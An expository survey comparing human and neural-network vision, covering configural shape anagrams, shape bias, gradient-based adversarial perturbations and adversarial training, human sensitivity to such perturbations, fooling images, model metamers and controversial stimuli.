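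The anagrams come from a diffusion model, a program that turns random noise into a picture by gradually removing noise to fit a written description. At each step, the program estimated what to remove to make the picture look more like a wolf. It then rearranged the picture's squares and estimated what to remove to make the result look more like an elephant. It put the squares of the second estimate back in their original order and combined the two estimates. After many steps, the picture fit the wolf description in one arrangement and the elephant description in the other.

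The researchers made 72 pairs of pictures from nine kinds of animal and tested 86 trained networks. Their configural shape score is the share of pairs in which an observer names both animals correctly. Random guessing would score 1/9 × 1/9, or about 1.2%. A network that ignored the order of the pieces would give the same answer to both pictures in a pair, so it would score 0 even though it could be right on half of the individual pictures.

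| Network | Training | Pairs correct (of 72) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Images with text | 56 | 77.8% |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | Images with text | 56 | 77.8% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Images without labels | 44 | 61.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | Labelled images | 17 | 23.6% |
| ResNet-50 | Labelled images | 12 | 16.7% |
| BagNet-33 | Labelled images | 4 | 5.5% |

The best networks came close to the human score, though the test has no pass mark. People saw each picture for 750 milliseconds, then a mask, and chose from the nine animals. The leading networks were all vision transformers trained either on images with text or on unlabeled images. Their results overturn the general claim that networks have no access to the arrangement of parts, although the claim still fits the older networks that Baker and colleagues based it on.

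Accuracy on photographs did not predict the score. SigLIP and the ViT trained on labelled images have almost the same ImageNet accuracy, at 75.0% and 76.4%, yet SigLIP solved 56 of the 72 pairs and the ViT solved 17. With so few pairs, the five-pair difference between the ViT and ResNet-50 is too small to rank them, but the 39-pair difference between SigLIP and the ViT is hard to attribute to chance.

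A network might also take a shortcut by using accidental patterns where two pieces meet. BagNets can detect such patterns but not relations between distant parts, and three versions solved only one, two and four pairs. More direct evidence comes from restricting which small patches of the image can exchange information within DINOv2. Limiting each patch to exchanges with patches one or two steps away lowered the score sharply, especially in the middle layers. Blocking these nearby exchanges and allowing only distant ones hardly changed the score.

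They also compared the internal activity produced by different pictures. In the last layers of EVA-CLIP, two wolves made from different pieces produced similar activity, while using the same pieces for a wolf and an elephant did not make their activity more similar. In ResNet-50, pictures made from the same pieces still produced the most similar activity in the final layer. *When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports that high-scoring networks keep precise position information into their deeper layers while they combine the content of distant patches.

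The cause of the high scores is less certain. The anagrams look like paintings in black on a grey background, a style rare in ImageNet but probably common among the web images used to train VLMs. Some networks may therefore have failed because they did not recognise animals painted in this style, whatever the arrangement. The activity in ResNet-50 suggests that style is not the whole explanation, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the training method from that of the number and variety of training images.

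The results also bear on a dispute about architecture. Kayyam (2026) argues in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, a position paper from the chip company BrainChip, that CNNs without feedback connections are biased towards texture because of their design, and that more data will not fix this. ResNet-50's low score fits that view. But SigLIP's network and the much weaker ViT share the same basic design, so a design that lets distant parts of an image interact is not enough unless the network also learns to use those interactions.

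### Preference for shape is not skill with shape

Researchers often treat a higher shape bias as a sign that a network perceives whole objects more as people do. Across the 86 networks, the correlation between shape bias and the configural shape score was 0.64, so each measure accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. Networks with a higher shape bias tend to be better at anagrams, but there are many exceptions.

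The clearest exceptions are networks modified in ways that increase shape bias, for example by training on repainted photographs. Their shape bias rose considerably, but their anagram scores improved little or not at all. A network's shape bias can rise because it relies less on texture, even if it gets no better at using shape. Suppose a network names the shape on 30 cue-conflict images and the texture on 70. If training makes it give answers that match neither cue on 50 of those 70, its shape bias rises from 30% to 60% (30 of the 50 answers that still match a cue), although it recognises no additional shapes.

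Doshi and colleagues changed the images instead of the networks. In the usual cue-conflict images, the texture covers the background as well as the object. With the background texture removed and the outlines unchanged, the networks' shape bias rose substantially. For ordinary networks, the increase was about as large as the one from training on repainted photographs.

This may help explain why ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 56% on Cutler's flat silhouettes, which had black backgrounds, but usually classifies the images from Geirhos and colleagues by texture. The two sets also differ in their categories and textures, so the background may not be the only reason. A shape bias describes a network's answers to a particular set of images, so comparing figures from different sets can be misleading.

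The configural shape score also predicted other abilities better than shape bias did. Its correlation with accuracy on noisy images was 0.81, compared with 0.62 for shape bias. For reliance on the object rather than its background, the correlations were 0.76 and 0.32. Better-trained networks may do well on all of these tests, so the correlations don't prove that using the arrangement of parts makes a network robust.

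A high anagram score also does not show that a network can use shape in every way. VLMs were among the best networks on anagrams, but they lost their advantage in Kato and colleagues' experiments when only the overall shape was available. Both results can be right, because the pieces of an anagram may still contain painted details, such as eyes or fur, that a silhouette lacks. A network could be good at relating detailed parts and still be poor at recognising a bare outline. Doshi and colleagues also compared people and networks only by their total scores, not by which anagrams they solved.

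## Small perturbations that change a model's answer, and sometimes a person's

Blur, noise and swapped textures are applied in the same way for every model, whereas an adversarial perturbation is derived from the model under test. Experiments since 2018 have found that some adversarial perturbations influence people slightly and others change what most people report. These findings complicate a long-held view among researchers that such perturbations are strong evidence that networks do not see as people do. Researchers held that view because a network could switch from "elephant" to "clock" while people noticed faint noise at most.

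### Following the gradient

During training, a program holds the images fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attack holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss. The program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, a list with one number for every pixel value. Each number gives the rate at which the loss would change if that value rose slightly. The one-step attack then moves every value by the same small amount, in whichever direction raises the loss:

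$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big)$$

The image is $x$, its recorded label is $y$, and $L$ is the loss for the network's output $f(x)$. The sign function replaces each positive number in the gradient with +1 and each negative number with −1. The limit $\epsilon$ (epsilon) is often 8/255 for small pictures, so no red, green or blue value changes by more than eight steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

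A linear classifier shows why such small steps can matter. Suppose that it computes a single score from the 3,072 values of a 32-by-32 colour picture and answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Its weights have an average absolute size of 0.01. The attack lowers every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one, so all the small effects add up:

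$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \frac{8}{255} \times 3072 \times 0.01 \approx 0.96$$

The attack would lower a score of 0.5 to −0.46, reducing the probability of "cat" from 62% to 39% and changing the answer. Random noise of the same size doesn't do this because it raises the score at some pixels and lowers it at others. If every weight had a size of exactly 0.01, random steps of 8/255 would typically shift the score by only about 0.017, or 1/55 as much as the attack. If the weights stay the same size, an attack can shift the score more in a larger picture because there are more pixels to change.

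A deep network is not linear, so its gradient is reliable only near the original image. A repeated attack therefore takes small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. If a pixel value moves past the limit, the program resets it to the limit. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) start from a small random change and take ten steps of 2/255 within a limit of 8/255. To get a particular wrong answer, the attacker picks a target label such as "dog" and changes the image to lower the loss for that label, instead of raising it for the correct one.

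### Training on attacked images

The standard defence, adversarial training, attacks every training image before the network learns from it. In symbols, the program looks for the weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{|\delta_i| \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta), y\big)\Big]$$

The inner part finds the perturbation $\delta$ within the limit that raises the loss most, and the outer part adjusts the weights to lower the average loss on the perturbed images. With a ten-step attack, each round of training takes about nine times as much computation. The network also loses some accuracy on ordinary photographs. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 pictures in ten categories, *VanillaBench* (2026) reports a drop of 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points compared with ordinary networks of the same architecture.

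Robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still labels correctly under attack, depends heavily on the attack used. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) tested one training method on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 8/255. The network scored 51.3% against a 50-step attack but 42.4% against AutoAttack, a standard set of four different attacks. At a limit of 12/255, a network trained with a one-step attack labelled 80% of unaltered images correctly but none of the images altered by AutoAttack.

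Any measured robust accuracy is an upper limit, because a better attack might fool the network on more images. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes an attack that fooled robust networks on more images than AutoAttack did, on ImageNet and on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 categories. The two attacks tied on one CIFAR-100 network.

### A defect or a useful pattern

One explanation for a network's sensitivity is a defect in the network. Training fits its answers to photographs but leaves them more or less arbitrary for slightly altered versions of them, and an attack finds those altered images.

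Ilyas and colleagues proposed another explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), arguing that networks learn patterns that predict the label but that people do not use. For example, a faint texture might be more common in photographs of dogs than of cats, so a network that learns to use it gets a lower loss. Adding the texture to a photograph of a cat then changes the network's answer because the texture is real evidence for "dog" in the training images.

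Testing a perturbation on a second network gives some evidence about whether it exploits a flaw in the first network's weights. If it does, it should have little effect on the second. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, computed perturbations that fooled ten CNNs at once and tried them on two further networks. The perturbations produced the intended wrong answer in 57% to 89% of cases, depending on the categories and the network. When flipped upside down before being added to the images, the same perturbations changed the answer on at most 1.5% of images. The effect therefore depends on how the perturbation lines up with the picture. But transfer doesn't rule out a defect that all the networks share, since they learned from the same photographs.

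In a more direct test, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed training images to push one network towards a wrong category, labelled the images with that category, and trained a new network on them. Nearly all the labels would have looked wrong to a person. The new network still classified ordinary photographs far better than chance, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that are associated with the categories. If they had only exploited defects in the first network, the new one would have learned nothing useful for classifying ordinary photographs.

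This does not show that every perturbation works that way, and it does not make the patterns harmless. A pattern can predict the label perfectly well in one collection and fail in the next, like the position of the stars and moons in the experiment on shortcut learning. From the user's point of view, a model that relies on such a pattern still has a defect.

It also leaves open whether people are sensitive to the same patterns. In 2019, Ford and colleagues argued on theoretical grounds that any classifier, human or machine, must have some adversarial images if it makes mistakes on noisy ones. People do make such mistakes, but the adversarial images that mislead a person need not be the ones that mislead a network, and only an experiment with people can show whether they overlap.

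### Perturbed images at a glance

Nobody can compute the gradient of a person's answer with respect to the pixels. Elsayed and colleagues therefore relied on transfer, hoping that perturbations that fooled ten networks would also have some effect on people. To improve the odds, they fed the networks images from a simulated retina, which blurred them increasingly towards the edges. They also allowed pixel changes of up to 32 steps out of 255, which people can see.

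The 38 participants saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a series of masks, and pressed one of two buttons. In each session they chose between dog and cat, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage. Some pictures had a perturbation designed to push networks towards the other option. Others had the same perturbation turned upside down, which damages the picture about as much but has almost no effect on networks.

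People made more mistakes when the perturbation was the right way up. The original paper shows the size of this effect only in charts, but *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) analyses the same data and gives a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 9 percentage points for the increase in errors. The ten networks used to generate the perturbations misclassified all these pictures, because the researchers had discarded any picture that failed to fool all ten.

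People could still have made more errors because the perturbation hid something important in the picture, such as a cat's ears, rather than because it suggested a dog. To test this, Elsayed and colleagues took a photograph of something else, such as an airplane, perturbed it towards "dog" or "cat", and made people choose between those two answers. If the perturbation only hid parts of the airplane, it should not favour either answer. In all three groups of categories, people chose the target significantly more than half the time, but the effect was significant only when they answered quickly.

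Elsayed and colleagues argued that they had fooled people rather than turned pictures of cats into pictures of dogs, because viewers with enough time generally still see the original animal. Their evidence for this was mostly informal. Veerabadran and colleagues later ran the cat and dog test without a time limit, and people still made mistakes on 13.5% of the perturbed pictures, compared with 8.9% of those with the perturbation turned upside down, so brief viewing doesn't fully explain the effect. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that such large perturbations may have covered parts of the picture that people needed.

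### A slight bias with unlimited time

In their own experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues used smaller changes, of 2 to 16 steps out of 255, and let people look for as long as they liked. In each trial, participants saw two versions of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a given category. Both versions showed the same object, so participants could not base their choice on it, and even a weak influence from the perturbation could show up over many trials. Each of the three main experiments had almost 400 participants, who each completed 96 such trials.

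In one experiment, both pictures showed the same kind of object, such as a cat. One perturbation raised networks' confidence in the label "cat" and the other lowered it. People tended to pick the first picture as more cat-like, but they might simply have picked the sharper one. In another experiment, one picture had a perturbation towards a wrong category and the other had the mirror image of that perturbation. Both pictures were therefore changed by the same amount, but they still differed in how distorted they looked.

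The third experiment avoids both problems. People saw two versions of the same image, such as an omelette, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks of trials they were asked which version looked more like a cat, and in others which looked more like a truck. Their choices shifted with the question, in the direction the networks predicted, whereas a preference for the sharper or cleaner picture would have led to the same choice both times.

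The shift in people's choices was small. On average across perturbation sizes, they chose the predicted picture 5 to 7 percentage points more often than the 50% expected from guessing. With the smallest perturbation, two steps out of 255, people chose it on 52% of trials, while a network that was not used to make the perturbations chose it on 85.3%. If a perturbation either decides the choice or leaves it to a coin toss, it decided about 4% of the human choices and 71% of the network's.

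A bias of this kind differs from a changed percept, where a person sees the omelette as a cat. Someone who sees two omelettes can still pick one as slightly more cat-like when the experimenter insists on an answer. If her percept had changed, she would also call the picture a cat when asked to name it on its own. When Veerabadran and colleagues tested this with single pictures, people made relatively few mistakes, even with changes of 16 steps. The results therefore show that people are sensitive to some of the information in the perturbations, but not that they make the same mistakes as the networks.

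The networks were also poor at predicting which pictures would influence people most. Across pictures, the human bias correlated with the bias of a separate network at 0.13 to 0.29 in the three experiments. With so many pictures, that is well above chance, but it leaves most of the variation in human bias unexplained.

Veerabadran and colleagues then compared perturbations from CNNs with perturbations from ViTs of similar accuracy. Tested separately, the two had about the same influence, at 51.5% and 52.5% of choices. When people had to choose between a picture perturbed using CNNs and one perturbed using ViTs, they clearly favoured the ViTs' version as more like the target. The ViTs' perturbations followed the edges in the photograph more closely, and people tended to prefer the picture whose perturbation had more edges, though the correlation was only 0.16.

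Both designs predicted human choices, and ViTs have little in common with the anatomy of the visual cortex, so the researchers attribute the overlap to statistical patterns in natural images that both people and networks pick up. That mostly fits the explanation from Ilyas and colleagues, but people seem to use at least some of these patterns too. They give them so little weight that they nearly always classify an image by the visible object.

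### Perturbations from adversarially trained networks

The perturbations described so far came mainly from networks with ordinary training. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) also computed perturbations from adversarially trained networks, and these had a far greater effect on people.

The researchers compared four versions of ResNet-50, one with ordinary training and three with adversarial training of different strengths. They limited the perturbation's L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. This limit allows large changes at some pixels if the rest change little. The 119 online participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, without a mask, then chose from nine animal categories.

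With perturbation size limited to 30, perturbations from the best adversarially trained network led people to abandon the original category in about 90% of their answers. Perturbations of the same size from the ordinary network had almost no effect. Perturbations aimed at a particular category led people to name it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by guessing. Blending in part of a photograph of the target animal, within the same limit, had no effect.

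These effects stayed about the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so they don't depend on brief viewing. They also go well beyond a bias between two nearly identical pictures, because people saw a single picture and chose a different category even though the original was among their options.

The difference probably arises because adversarial training teaches a network to ignore any pattern that a tiny change can add or remove. To change the network's answer, an attack then has to alter features that are harder to fake, such as the outline of a snout or the markings on a wing, and people use those features too. Gaziv and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but they found that the strength of the training mattered. A network trained against perturbations with an L2 norm of 1 was much less effective at misleading people than one trained against a norm of 3.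 Raising the norm to 10 brought no further gain.

How surprising the result is depends on what counts as small. The pictures had 150,528 values on a scale from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over all of them, an L2 norm of 30 would move each value by

$$\frac{30}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \approx 0.077$$

or about 20 steps out of 255. That is more than the largest change in Veerabadran and colleagues' main experiments, and ten times the norm that the best network met in training. Gaziv and colleagues chose 30 because random noise up to that size hardly affects people. They also point out that two ImageNet photographs typically lie about 130 apart, so the perturbed picture is still much closer to its original than to other photographs. The change is small in that sense, but it is not invisible.

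People were also less sensitive than a second adversarially trained network, typically needing perturbations about twice as large before their answers changed as often. Even so, the study contradicts the assumption that no perturbation of this size changes people's answers. A changed answer is also not always an error. If the perturbation makes a recognisable bird appear over a dog, a person who answers "bird" has described the picture correctly, although the experiment counts the answer as a departure from the original label.

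### Can an attacked picture lose its label?

Benchmarks of robustness face the same problem, because they count the original label as correct even after the attack. Bartoldson and colleagues examined how often this is a mistake on CIFAR-10 when an attack can change each pixel value by at most 8/255. They first trained a large CNN adversarially, mostly on synthetic images, and it classified 93.68% of the unaltered test images and 73.71% of the attacked ones correctly. The second figure was the record in 2024 and is still high in 2026, as the robust networks that *VanillaBench* charts for this test score between 27% and 64%.

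AutoAttack had fooled the network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions of these images, and later the unaltered versions. The researchers assumed that people would label all the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, which gave an estimated human accuracy of 90.46%. This figure implies that the three people were right on about 64% of the attacked images they labelled.

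GPT-4, an early VLM, also labelled the images. The researchers called an image valid if at least two of the four observers gave the original label, or if one of the people gave it with high confidence. The remaining 727 images were invalid. In some, nobody could make out a clear object. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong category, such as "dog" for a picture originally of a horse.

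Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that 100% is the wrong target, because a network could reach it only by giving labels that no longer fit the pictures. They also fitted curves to the results of more than 200 training runs and found that robust accuracy would level off at about 90% even with unlimited data and computing power. This limit agrees with the human figure, which they take as support for their conclusion.

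The agreement is less exact than it looks. The researchers' conversion from loss to accuracy gives a limit of 90% with one of their fitted formulas for the loss and 87% with another. Both limits are long extrapolations from networks that scored far lower.

The human figure is uncertain in both directions. Nobody labelled the 7,371 attacked images that the network got right, and if people misread just 5% of them, human accuracy would fall to about 87%. But not every human error was due to the attack, since many CIFAR-10 pictures are hard to recognise at 32 by 32 pixels. The three people's accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the unaltered versions, which implies that they also misclassified more than a tenth of the unaltered ones. Roughly a third of the human errors might therefore have occurred without the attack.

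The comparison also favours people because the pictures they saw were designed to fool the network, using the network's own weights. As the researchers acknowledge, their figure does not measure how people would do against an attack aimed at them.

The main point holds despite these objections, because it requires only that some images no longer match their original label, and Gaziv and colleagues' results make that plausible for any attack on a sufficiently robust network. But it changes less than one might expect, because when the researchers removed the invalid images, the network's and people's scores rose by about the same amount.

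| | All 10,000 images | Without the 727 invalid images |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People (estimate) | 90.46% | 96.46% |
| Difference | 16.75 points | 16.97 points |

Even with the changed target, the network remains about 17 points below the human level. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that closing the gap by scaling up current methods would take about 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024.

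Removing images in this way could also only raise the network's score, because only images that had fooled it could count as invalid. The other 7,371 may include pictures in which most people would see a dog while the network still answers "horse". The benchmark counts these answers as successes. They may well be useful for security, if the aim is to recover what the camera recorded before someone tampered with the file, but they should count as errors in a test of human-like classification.

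The shared mistakes on deceptive pictures suggest that adversarial training brings a network's errors closer to people's, but the study's data are not enough to measure how much closer. People labelled only pictures that the network had got wrong, and error consistency cannot be calculated without pictures that it got right. Calculating it would require people to label a random sample of all the attacked images, including those on which the attack failed.

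## Images built from a model to expose what it ignores

Researchers can use a model to build a whole image, often starting from random noise, whereas an adversarial perturbation slightly changes an existing photograph. A program alters the image step by step to raise or lower a quantity computed from the model. This quantity can be the model's confidence in one label, the similarity between its internal activity for the new image and for a photograph, or its disagreement with a second model. People's judgments of the finished image can then show that the model labels it as an object they do not see in it, or that the model ignores differences that matter to them.

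### Fooling images

In 2015, Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune built pictures that looked meaningless but received confident labels from a CNN. They searched for pictures $x$ that maximised $p(y \mid x)$, the probability the network gave to a chosen label $y$. Their evolutionary algorithm made random changes to a set of pictures, kept the ones with the highest probability and repeated the process. Depending on how the program encoded the pictures, the results looked like television static or like regular patterns of lines and curves. The network labelled one pattern of crossed red lines "baseball". The researchers described some of the pictures as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes".

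If a network labels a picture with 99% confidence and people see no object in it, the network is responding to something that is not enough for a person to recognize the object. But an ordinary classifier must assign every image to one of its categories, and it is trained to tell cats from dogs, not to tell either from static. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, therefore consider such fooling images a less direct test of a model's boundary between two categories.

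Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, questioned whether the pictures were meaningless to people. They showed 200 people 48 of the patterned images, each with two labels, the network's own and one taken at random from the other 47 images. Participants guessed which label the network had chosen and were right 74% of the time. In a harder version, the options were the network's first and second choices, such as "bagel" and "pretzel" for a round golden blob, and 91% of participants still picked the first choice more often than chance.

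Other participants saw all 48 labels at once. Of those who had to guess the network's label, 88% agreed with the network at above-chance rates. When the experimenters asked "What is this?" instead, 90% did. Zhou and Firestone concluded that people and networks classify such images in related ways.

### Counting people and counting answers

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed these results and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. With 48 images and 48 labels, a person who guesses will match the network once on average. Zhou and Firestone therefore counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the network, along with half of those who had exactly one. By that rule, 45% of blindfolded participants would count as agreeing. None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels matched the network on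 half of the images or more.

The 88% and 90% are shares of people, and they show that the agreement was not due to chance. To measure how strong the agreement was, Dujmović and colleagues calculated the average share of answers that matched. The last column of the table corrects these averages for guessing, so guessing alone would give 0%.

| Zhou and Firestone's test | Options | Matching answers | Guessing | Corrected |
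|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's label or a random one | 2 | 74.2% | 50% | 48% |
| Network's first or second choice | 2 | 61.6% | 50% | 23% |
| Guess the network's label | 48 | 10.1% | 2.1% | 8% |
| "What is this?" | 48 | 10.0% | 2.1% | 8% |
| Match a label to a picture of static | 8 | 29.0% | 12.5% | 19% |

People can reach both 74% with two labels and 10% with 48 without recognising any objects, just by ruling out labels that don't fit. Suppose they have no idea about half of the images, but can use the colours and lines in the other half to narrow the 48 labels down to five, including the network's. They would then match the network on about 11% of trials with all 48 labels and on about 73% with two, because they can usually rule out a random second label for the images in that other half. These figures are close to the real ones.

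The answers to individual images also suggest that people chose labels by elimination. A few images, such as one of a chain-link fence, did look like their label, but on 21 of the 48 images, people agreed with the network at or below chance. When people could choose from all 48 labels, the network's label was their most common answer for at most about a quarter of the images, and on average it ranked ninth or tenth.

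### Choosing the labels and the pictures

Dujmović and colleagues then tested directly whether people were choosing labels by elimination, using ten of the images with four labels each. One group of 100 people chose between the network's label and three random ones, and matched the network on 49.8% of trials. For a second group, the other three labels each shared a visible feature with the picture. For example, a glowing orange curve that the network called a volcano came with the options "lighter", "missile", "table lamp" and "volcano". Agreement fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The network had given its label more than 99% confidence even though these alternatives and hundreds of others were available.

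The choice of pictures had an equally large effect. Nguyen and colleagues had made five images for each label, and Dujmović and colleagues asked people which of the five looked most and least like the labelled object. New participants agreed with the network's labels far more often than chance on the best images and less often than chance on the worst, although the network was equally confident about both.

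For some types of image, the agreement between people and networks disappeared. With ten options, people matched the network on about 26% of the images built for ImageNet networks, but did no better than guessing on static built for a network that reads handwritten digits. Dujmović and colleagues also made new static images to fool two ImageNet networks. When people were asked which of three images matched a given category, they chose none of the new images correctly significantly more often than chance.

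Their last experiment used 20 images that at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way. If such a label reflected something that any good visual system picks up, people should have agreed with it more. They chose it more often than chance when the alternatives were random, but less often than chance when the alternatives were similar-looking.

These experiments show that the pictures contain enough information for a network to choose one of 1,000 categories, but usually only enough for a person to rule out the least likely ones. They don't establish a typical level of agreement between people and networks, because the researchers chose some labels and pictures to make agreement difficult, just as random labels had made it easy. Zhou and Firestone's result still holds in a weaker form, since some fooling images contain colours and shapes that suggest the label to people as well.

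The two groups also disagree about the cause. Zhou and Firestone suggest that networks may pick up patterns too faint for human eyes, in which case the difference would lie in eyesight rather than recognition. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the same algorithm produced some images that people could match and others that they could not. They add that changing an object's colour or pose can fool a network, even though people can easily see such changes.

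### Model metamers

Model metamers can test each stage of a network's processing, whereas fooling images test its final answer. The word "metamer" comes from research on colour, where it refers to mixtures of light that have different wavelengths but look identical because they affect the eye's three kinds of colour sensor equally. Later stages of vision cannot recover the difference because the eye has already discarded it.

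A network discards differences too. If one of its stages only added up two neighbouring pixel values, the pairs 3 and 5, and 7 and 1, would both give 8, and every later stage would treat them as the same. To find out what real networks discard, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, recorded a network's activity at one stage for a photograph $x$. They then started from white noise $x'$ and used the gradient to change its pixels until the activity at that stage, $a_k$, was nearly the same. The quantity to minimise was the distance between the two patterns of activity, relative to the size of the original one:

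$$d = \frac{\lVert a_k(x') - a_k(x) \rVert}{\lVert a_k(x) \rVert}$$

If a picture produces nearly the same activity as the photograph at one stage of the network, it does so at all later stages too, including the network's answer. The researchers kept only pictures that got the same label as the photograph and whose activity was much more similar to the photograph's than the activity of two random photographs would be to each other.

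If people recognise objects the way the network does, they should put the metamer and the photograph in the same category, even if they can see a difference between the two. If they can't categorise both the same way, the network has discarded information that they need. Passing this test proves little by itself, because a model that copied its input unchanged would discard nothing and always pass.

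In each experiment, about 20 people saw pictures, each followed by a noise mask, and chose one of 16 categories for each picture. The first tests used five networks trained on ImageNet, including the two that then ranked highest for predicting recordings from the primate visual system. Later tests used five networks trained on larger collections. For all ten networks, people recognised metamers from the early stages but did worse with each later stage, and were close to guessing by the last. Many of the late metamers looked like noise, and people's wrong answers to them showed no reliable pattern, so the pictures did not suggest a particular wrong object.

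The good scores at early stages are weak evidence of human-like processing. Early stages discard little, so their metamers closely resemble the original photograph, and people would recognise them even if the network's processing had nothing in common with their own.

### What made metamers easier to recognise

Feather and colleagues next tested several possible causes. Networks trained without labels produced late-layer metamers that were just as hard to recognise, so training with labels was not the cause. A preference for texture was not the cause either, because training on repainted photographs, which raises shape bias, did not make the metamers easier to recognise.

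Adversarial training made the metamers of every network tested significantly easier for people to recognise, while training with random perturbations of the same size did not. Metamers from the networks' late stages were still harder to recognise than photographs, even though people had only 16 options to choose from.

The benefit did not depend on how robust the training had made a network. Across 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between a network's robustness and how recognisable its metamers were was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two altered versions of AlexNet were equally robust to adversarial perturbations. One had filters that prevent aliasing, the false patterns that appear when a fine texture is sampled too coarsely, and the other began with a stage modelled on the primary visual cortex. People recognised the first version's metamers much more often, mainly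 those from its middle stages. Accuracy on distorted images did not predict how recognisable a network's metamers were either.

Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to the other networks, which generally could not recognise metamers from the late stages of an ordinary ResNet-50. Across networks and stages, the metamers that were hard for people to recognise were mostly hard for other networks too. What a network ignores is therefore often specific to that network, rather than shared by networks in general but not by people. Adversarial training seems to reduce this specificity, since other networks also recognised metamers from adversarially trained networks more easily.

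This need not conflict with the high error consistency between networks, which tend to fail on the same silhouettes and line drawings. Those pictures still resemble photographs in many ways, so networks trained on the same photographs may well treat them alike. A search that starts from noise can end up far from any training image, where training does little to make two networks agree.

### Using human answers to guide the search

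Feather and colleagues' method finds pictures that are equivalent for a network and then checks whether people agree. Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) reversed this procedure in *MAME* (multidimensional adaptive metamer exploration), using people's answers to determine how far to change a picture. A network supplies only the directions of change, and the method searches for the largest change that people fail to notice.

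At three stages of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the researchers measured how strongly each pair of filters responded together across the whole image, which describes texture but not layout. They then found the main ways these measurements vary from one photograph to another, and altered pictures in those ways.

In each trial, a participant saw the original and the altered picture one after the other, then saw one of them again and said which it was. The program made the change smaller after two correct answers in a row and larger after one mistake. The size of the change settles where a participant has a 50% chance of giving two correct answers in a row, so the probability of each correct answer is the square root of 0.5, or 70.7%. Eight people completed 1,350 trials each.

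Changes based on the network's first stage had to be much larger than changes based on its two later stages before people noticed them. This held when the researchers measured the changes in the pictures, for example by contrast. They infer that the network's early processing matches human vision less well than its late processing, whereas Feather and colleagues found the largest failures at late stages.

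The two results do not directly conflict, because people can notice a change in a picture and still name the object, and they can miss a change that affects a network's output. MAME also used only texture measurements and showed pictures 4 to 12 degrees from the centre of gaze, where people see fine detail poorly. Their thresholds for the first stage rose with this distance. The gap between early and late stages might be smaller for pictures shown at the centre of gaze.

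### Making two models disagree

Metamers and fooling images are each built from a single model. To find out which of two models classifies images more like people do, a researcher needs images on which the models disagree, and accurate models disagree on very few ordinary test images.

A small lead in accuracy doesn't settle the matter either. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, point out that a model's lead may come from a shortcut, such as telling pets from wild animals by the traces that different cameras leave in the images.

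Golan and colleagues therefore build pictures on which two models confidently disagree. Suppose model A should see a 7 and model B a 3. The program starts from noise and changes the picture to raise this score:

$$c = \min\{\,p_A(7),\; 1-p_A(3),\; p_B(3),\; 1-p_B(7)\,\}$$

The researchers had each model evaluate every digit separately, so it could detect several digits in a picture or none. If A gives 0.90 to "7" and 0.05 to "3", while B gives 0.80 to "3" and 0.10 to "7", the picture's score is the smallest of 0.90, 1 − 0.05, 0.80 and 1 − 0.10, which is 0.80. Taking the minimum prevents high confidence in A from making up for uncertainty in B. The researchers accepted pictures with a score of at least 0.75.

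If model A classifies an image as a 7 and model B classifies it as a 3, at least one model is wrong about how people see it, whatever they answer. A person who sees a 7 contradicts B, one who sees a 3 contradicts A, and one who sees no digit contradicts both. Experimenters therefore don't have to assume a correct label in advance, whereas they do with adversarial perturbations.

Golan and colleagues compared nine models of handwritten digits. They selected 20 pictures for each of the 36 pairs of models and added 100 ordinary digits. Thirty people rated how likely each digit was to be present in each picture, and could give every digit a zero. The researchers correlated these ratings with the models' probabilities.

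Pictures made by pitting two standard classifiers against each other usually meant nothing to people. One of these classifiers was also trained on pictures without digits but still detected digits in meaningless patterns, so adding such examples was not enough to solve the problem of fooling images. The best model overall was a generative one, which learns what pictures of each digit look like and measures how well a new picture fits each digit. Pictures made by pitting it against a standard classifier nearly always looked to people like the digit the generative model had detected.

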